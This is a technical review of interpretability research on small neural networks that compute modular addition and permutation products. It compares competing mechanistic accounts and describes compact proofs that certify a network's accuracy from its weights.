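The researchers examined hundreds of trained networks to see whether two published models were typical. They recorded which input pair (a, b) produced each neuron's largest activation, because a simple neuron with matched phases responds most strongly when a = b. They then compared the distributions of these pairs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distributions for networks with constant and trainable attention were only 0.03 apart. Both were about 0.1 from the distribution for networks that receive the sum of the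 two embeddings, and between 0.17 and 0.20 from the distribution for networks that receive the embeddings concatenated.

They also computed Betti numbers for 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers. In the first layer, both kinds of attention mostly gave a disc, and end-to-end embeddings gave a torus. Circles appeared in later layers. For the outputs, the software sometimes reported a disc where the researchers expected a ring. In every case they checked by hand, it had missed a small hole. This error is less worrying in the first layer, because a Clock's ring would have a large hole.

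### From the disc to the answer

If the pairs form a disc before the ReLU, the network still has to produce waves in a + b. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how networks that receive the sum of the two embeddings do this. With n = 23 and 512 neurons, each neuron learned a single frequency. Its output weights followed a wave of the same frequency with twice the input phase, and the phases of neurons that shared a frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

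The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see if neurons square their inputs, as in the theory that He and colleagues develop. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces several terms, one of which is cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). Multiplying by an output weight of cos(wc + 2φ) and averaging over evenly spread phases cancels the terms that still depend on φ. What remains is

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

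This is the Pizza's score with its first factor squared. A network can therefore compute sinusoidal functions of a + b by starting from vector addition, without using attention to multiply.

It also resolves an apparent conflict over individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues found that products of waves described 433 of their 512 neurons well, whereas McCracken and colleagues found simple sums. Both descriptions can be right, because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after the ReLU, McCracken and colleagues fitted pre-activations, and a nonlinear function of a sum of waves contains products of those waves. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to the attention and feed-forward blocks together. Zhong and colleagues claimed more specifically that attention does the multiplication, and the disc is evidence against that claim.

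### What remains in dispute

Neither Nanda and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues appear to have published a reply. The case that the published Clock model forms a disc is strong, but the two kinds of network may still differ in some respects.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated gradient symmetricity using all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used 100 chosen at random. The scores of some networks with constant and trainable attention overlapped, so the metric can't reliably classify a single network. The two groups were still 0.78 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label this difference "very strong" in their table, but in the text they describe the groups as very close on all metrics. The difference may arise because changing an embedding in a network with trainable attention also changes the attention weights, which can make the gradients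 asymmetric even when the pairs form a disc.

The outputs may differ too. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in the outputs of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. If the network had produced pure Pizza scores, the formula could have explained at most about 81%, because it lacks their factor that depends on a − b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that, with trainable attention, a few first-layer neurons contain a wave in a + b as well as the simple form. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity, which leaves a small role for the multiplication that the Clock requires.

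They claim more broadly that all four architectures learn one universal kind of shape, because a disc is a linear projection of a torus. But the projection loses information, because it maps every pair of inputs that lie opposite each other on the circle to the centre of the disc, whatever their sum. On the torus, these pairs are distinct points. Counting a disc and a torus as the same shape makes the claim much easier to satisfy.

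Not all networks learn circular embeddings either. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to perfect accuracy, but only 34% of the one-layer models and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones passed their test for circles. The test requires each of the first four principal components to be a wave of one frequency, so some of the networks that failed may have ordinary circles but components that mix two frequencies. Analysing each frequency separately, as the later work does, avoids that problem.

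### Why circles form, and in what order

Waves suit the task, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains why training produces them by deriving them from the training data. For a fixed a, the correct answer is b shifted by a, so the table that matches each b to its answer is a shift matrix. All shift matrices share the same sine and cosine eigenvectors, for the same reason that circulant tables of word associations do. Early in training, each frequency within a neuron grows almost independently, and the one with the best random start eventually dominates. Weight decay shrinks the neurons in which no frequency grows fast enough.

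Earlier researchers found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the use of waves suited to addition rather than multiplication. Modulo 7, each nonzero number is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. If we order the numbers by their exponents, multiplication becomes addition modulo 6, and the embeddings contain only a few frequencies. This relabelling comes from the task itself, unlike an arbitrary relabelling, which can make any set of points a group.

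The circles grow gradually. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on new pairs jumped. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that the output weights form a circle first and the embeddings follow. The training signal for an embedding passes back through the output weights. Once those weights lie in a plane, the signal can move the embeddings only within a matching plane, and weight decay shrinks their components outside it.

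This argument is mainly theoretical. Tan and colleagues take the observation that output weights organise first largely from earlier studies. They assume that the network adds the two embeddings as vectors and that the output weights lie in a single plane. In Nanda and colleagues' network, however, the output weights spanned ten dimensions, two for each frequency.

The theory also addresses why networks would learn a circle. Classification networks often show neural collapse, in which the vectors for the different classes end up equally far apart. For n = 97, this takes 96 dimensions. Tan and colleagues calculate that, compared with this arrangement, a circle increases the classification loss by only about 0.24 but reduces a measure of the weights' size from 96.5 to 13.9. The circle therefore has the lower total loss when the penalty coefficient on that measure exceeds about 0.003.

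They compare only those two arrangements. The same calculation for five equally weighted circles gives a loss increase of about 0.05 and a size of 31.1. With a penalty of 0.003, five circles are better than either one circle or 96 dimensions. One circle is the best of the three only when the penalty exceeds about 0.011.

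## Can an account of the structure be proved from the weights?

For some small networks, an account of the structure can be proved from the weights. If the account is precise enough, researchers can turn it into a program that reads the weights and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. They have tried this on networks trained to multiply permutations of five objects. Successful interventions had supported two earlier accounts of these networks, but neither account fully explained how the neurons work together. Using a more detailed account, researchers could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks.

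### Rearranging three objects

A permutation moves objects among a fixed number of places. The product xy of two permutations means doing y first and then x. For example, if y moves the object in place 3 to place 2, and x moves the object in place 2 to place 1, then xy moves the object in place 3 to place 1. Three objects have six permutations: doing nothing, three swaps, and two cycles that move every object. These form the group S₃. Unlike calendar shifts, permutations can give a different result when we do them in the other order.

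If the corners of an equilateral triangle centred at the origin are numbered 1, 2 and 3, each permutation of the corners corresponds to one way of moving the triangle onto itself. Swaps are reflections, cycles are turns of 120° in either direction, and each movement has a 2 × 2 matrix. These six matrices are a group representation of S₃. It is irreducible, meaning that it contains no smaller representation, because no line through the centre stays in place under all six movements. By contrast, the 3 × 3 matrices that rearrange three coordinates are reducible, because they all keep the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1) in place.

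S₃ has two other irreducible representations, which assign a single number to each permutation. The trivial representation gives 1 to everything. The sign representation gives 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. (In modular addition, each frequency that a network learns corresponds to an irreducible representation.)

A subgroup is a group inside a group. The permutation that does nothing and the one that swaps places 1 and 2 form a subgroup of S₃, because they are the permutations that leave the object in place 3 where it is. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Multiplying this subgroup on the left gives three cosets of two permutations each, and both permutations in a coset move the object in place 3 to the same place. If we multiply on the right, each coset contains the permutations that bring the object from one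 particular place to place 3.

The group S₅ consists of the 120 permutations of five objects, so there are 14,400 pairs to multiply. Its standard representation is a set of 4 × 4 matrices that permute five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, just as the matrices of S₃ permute the corners of the triangle.

### Matrices or cosets?

The networks have a separate embedding for each of the two permutations, x and y, followed by one hidden layer, typically of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y and applies the ReLU. The output weights turn the activations into a score for every possible answer z.

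*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that these networks multiply matrices. In this account, the embeddings contain the entries of ρ(x) and ρ(y), the neurons compute ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), and the score for z is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). When z is the right answer, this product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace. For the triangle, the trace is 2 for the identity, 0 for a reflection and −1 for a 120° turn.

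In one network trained on S₅, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The embeddings used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the 4 × 4 matrices. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the directions in the hidden layer that carry the standard matrix of xy, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 that results from giving every answer the same probability. But those directions accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the relevant neurons, and the researchers did not fully explain how the ReLUs produce the product.

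Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. They found that the two numbers each neuron adds are nearly constant on cosets. In an example based on theirs, one neuron responds to whether xy moves the object in place 3 to place 1. Let k be the place where y puts the object from place 3, and let j be the place whose object x moves to place 1. The neuron adds these numbers:

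| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from x, if j is this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from y, if k is this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If j = k, the numbers cancel and xy moves the object in place 3 to place 1. If the neuron is active, xy does not make that move, and the output weights favour answers that don't make it either. The ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. There are 25 such moves to test, one for each starting place and destination, and together the results identify the permutation.

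In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects, more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these were almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

The match between scores and traces can't settle the disagreement, because counting cosets produces the same match. Suppose a network scores z by counting the places whose objects xy and z move to the same destination. This count equals the number of places that xyz⁻¹ leaves unchanged. In S₃ it is 3 for the identity, 1 for a swap and 0 for a cycle, always one more than the trace in the standard representation. The same is true in S₅. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this correlation.

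### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, combined the two accounts. They start from a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute, such as the three corners of the triangle or the five points in four dimensions. They call this a ρ-set. The network has a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ in the set, so nine for the triangle and 25 for the five points. All these neurons share one further vector, a. Up to scaling, each contributes this amount to the score for z:

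−(b · ρ(z)b′) × ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

For the triangle, b · ρ(x)a always equals the dot product of a with one of the corners, and only the coset of x determines which corner. The neuron's input from x is therefore constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties must have this form, so their account of a single neuron's input from x follows from the other two combined. Their account adds a description of how the neurons fit together. The neurons share the same a, every pair of vectors occurs with equal weight, and each neuron's output weights match its input weights.

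These extra conditions make the network equivariant in both inputs. Changing x or y only reshuffles the vectors in the set, so the total contribution of all the pairs depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity permutation exactly when z = xy. For example, if the triangle's corners have length 1 and their dot products with a are 1, 0 and −1, the correct answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 each, and the other three score −1 each. All 36 input pairs (x, y) from S₃ give these six scores, although the answers that receive them differ.

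A theorem explains part of this structure. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training almost surely drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). The matrix that describes how the neuron uses the representation also ends up with rank one, so two vectors specify it if the representation is real, as in b · ρ(x)a. The proof assumes that neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, that training includes every pair, and that the scores start close to zero. The theorem does not require the vectors to come from a finite set that the group permutes.

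According to Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, which representations training selects is still an open problem. Wu and colleagues suggest that the size of the ρ-set matters. Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard representation of S₅ more often than its product with the sign, since both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for the product, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the product. A representation with 6 × 6 matrices would need 400, and none of the 50 networks Chughtai and colleagues counted had learned it.

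### From an account to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a way to test such accounts. They write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and they prove that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The proof for a particular network consists of that argument and a record of the program's run. A program that always returns 0 would meet this condition but tell us nothing about the network, while one that runs the network on every possible input would give the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works. A compact proof uses an account of the network to get close to the true accuracy with less computation than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for judging causal accounts in general,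 because it measures accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues tested this approach on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. Running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses part of the account guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than running every input. A proof that relies more heavily on the account takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

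For networks that multiply permutations, Wu and colleagues' program works as follows.

1. It builds an idealised network. The account assigns each neuron a representation, a pair of vectors and a vector a. The program checks that the matrices really permute the vectors, that a is the same throughout each circuit and that every pair has equal weight. It then writes down the weights that would fit the account exactly.
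2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. Equivariance makes this gap the same for all 14,400 inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough.
3. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's errors could reduce that gap.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of them correctly, so their share of the total is a guaranteed accuracy.

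In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 0.5, so the margin is 1.5. If every score in the real network is within 0.7 of its ideal value, the right answer scores at least 1.3 and every wrong one at most 1.2, so the network must answer correctly. If the scores can be off by 0.8, the order could reverse. The program then can't count the input, even if the network answers it correctly.

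Limiting the errors could easily take as long as running every input. To avoid this, let h be the real network's hidden activations for an input, and u(z) its output weights for the answer z. Let h̃ and ũ(z) be the idealised versions. Apart from the bias, which the program handles separately, the score for z can differ between the networks by at most

‖u(z) − ũ(z)‖ · ‖h‖ + ‖ũ(z)‖ · ‖h − h̃‖

The program finds the largest output-weight lengths over all 120 answers once and reuses them for every input, so it doesn't compute 120 scores for each of the 14,400 inputs. For a fixed number of neurons, its running time grows with the square of the group's size, while the time to check every input grows with the cube.

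### One hundred networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, all with an accuracy of about 100%, and compared three programs.

| Program | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | – |
| Coset account | 0% | – |

The ρ-set guarantees were mostly close to either 100% or 0%. They reached at least 95% for 45 networks. A different 45 networks, which the account doesn't fit, contributed almost nothing to the overall mean, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%.

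All 100 networks had both of the properties reported earlier: neurons that use a single irreducible representation, and neurons that are constant on cosets. A researcher who checked only those properties would have considered every network explained. The attempt at a proof revealed that in about half of them, either the vector a varied from neuron to neuron or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Either problem breaks the argument that one run of the idealised network covers all inputs. The networks in which a varied tended to have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution.

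Wu and colleagues identified many of these problems by inspecting networks with poor guarantees, so the 91.7% describes a group that they selected partly after seeing the results. This selection doesn't affect the validity of any individual guarantee. They also ran an automated search several times for each network and kept the account that gave the best guarantee. This doesn't affect validity either, because the program is valid whatever account it receives. However, the 0.75 seconds don't include the search, so the account makes the guarantee faster to check but not necessarily faster to obtain.

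### The same interventions on addition

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with interventions on their 128 networks. For example, they reversed the sign of the numbers that each neuron receives from one permutation or from both. As the account predicts, the numbers still cancelled when both signs changed but not when only one did. To find out how much such results prove, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are 0 alone and the whole group, so the coset account can't apply. The table gives the mean accuracy after each change.

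| Change | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention had an effect in the same direction in both groups, so these results don't favour the coset account over whatever method the addition networks use. The interventions could have refuted the account, for example if reversing both signs had ruined accuracy, but the results support it only weakly.

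Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss on S₅. Stander and colleagues counted this as evidence against the matrix multiplication account, which gave no reason to expect it. But ReLU(s) is half of s + |s|, and in the ρ-set formula the terms from s cancel in the sum over all pairs, so switching to the absolute value doubles the scores. If the network already answers correctly, doubling the scores raises the probability it gives the right answer and lowers its loss. The same replacement also lowered the loss in the addition networks, from 0.071 to 0.0045.

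A proof avoids this problem by covering every input and every difference between the real weights and the ideal ones. It also leaves the activations unchanged, so it can't create an effect through a normally dormant pathway. But it doesn't replace interventions, because they can provide strong evidence against an account and a failed proof can't.

### Why a true account can fail

The 0% for the coset account doesn't mean the account is false. Stander and colleagues explained that a neuron's two inputs cancel when the product lies in a certain coset, but many choices of numbers would make that happen, including some for which the inputs also nearly cancel for other products. Their account also doesn't specify most of the output weights or the bias, and the program has to use the worst case for everything an account leaves unspecified. It found positive margins, but they were much smaller than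 the possible errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, so someone else might get a better guarantee from the same account.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a kind of ablation in which the unexplained parts of a network take the most damaging values possible. Suppose each of 128 neurons differs from the account enough to change a score by 0.01. Errors with random signs typically add up to about 0.11, but without information about their signs, the program must allow for 1.28. An account can therefore describe a network well on ordinary inputs and still give no guarantee.

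A guarantee also covers only the quantity that the program calculates. When Wu and colleagues adapted their method to the loss, which reflects confidence as well as accuracy, they got no meaningful limit. They got useful accuracy guarantees for some networks trained on two other groups, but the account fitted fewer of these networks. It failed for 48% of those trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

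### Larger models

Proofs of this kind still work only on small models, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes. One obstacle is that someone has to write an account by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a network that rewrites the activations of many layers at once as a sum of learned features. The proof treats the crosscoder's reconstruction as the idealised network and follows the possible error from layer to layer:

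error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in that layer

K is a limit on how much the layer can magnify a difference between two activations. If K were 3, an error in one layer could be 81 times larger four layers later. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful limit within a single feed-forward layer but none for the whole model.

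Other researchers prove claims about a circuit, a small part of a network that performs one task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits in image models. Unlike testing on a finite set of images, this method can prove that a circuit agrees with the full model for every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of an image.

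In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked with a language model about the size of GPT-2 on the task of choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. An automated solver proved that a circuit with three connections makes the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to its final activations don't alter that choice. The proof applies to a circuit that Somani rebuilt, because circuits extracted from the trained model were often nearly right but not exact on new prompts. To rebuild it, Somani removed the model's normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with short programs and retrained the weights that connect those programs to the rest of the model.

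The solver also checks the prompts one at a time, so the result applies only to those prompts. For a closely related task, choosing between two kinds of closing bracket, the only exact circuit Somani found used all 144 of the model's attention heads.
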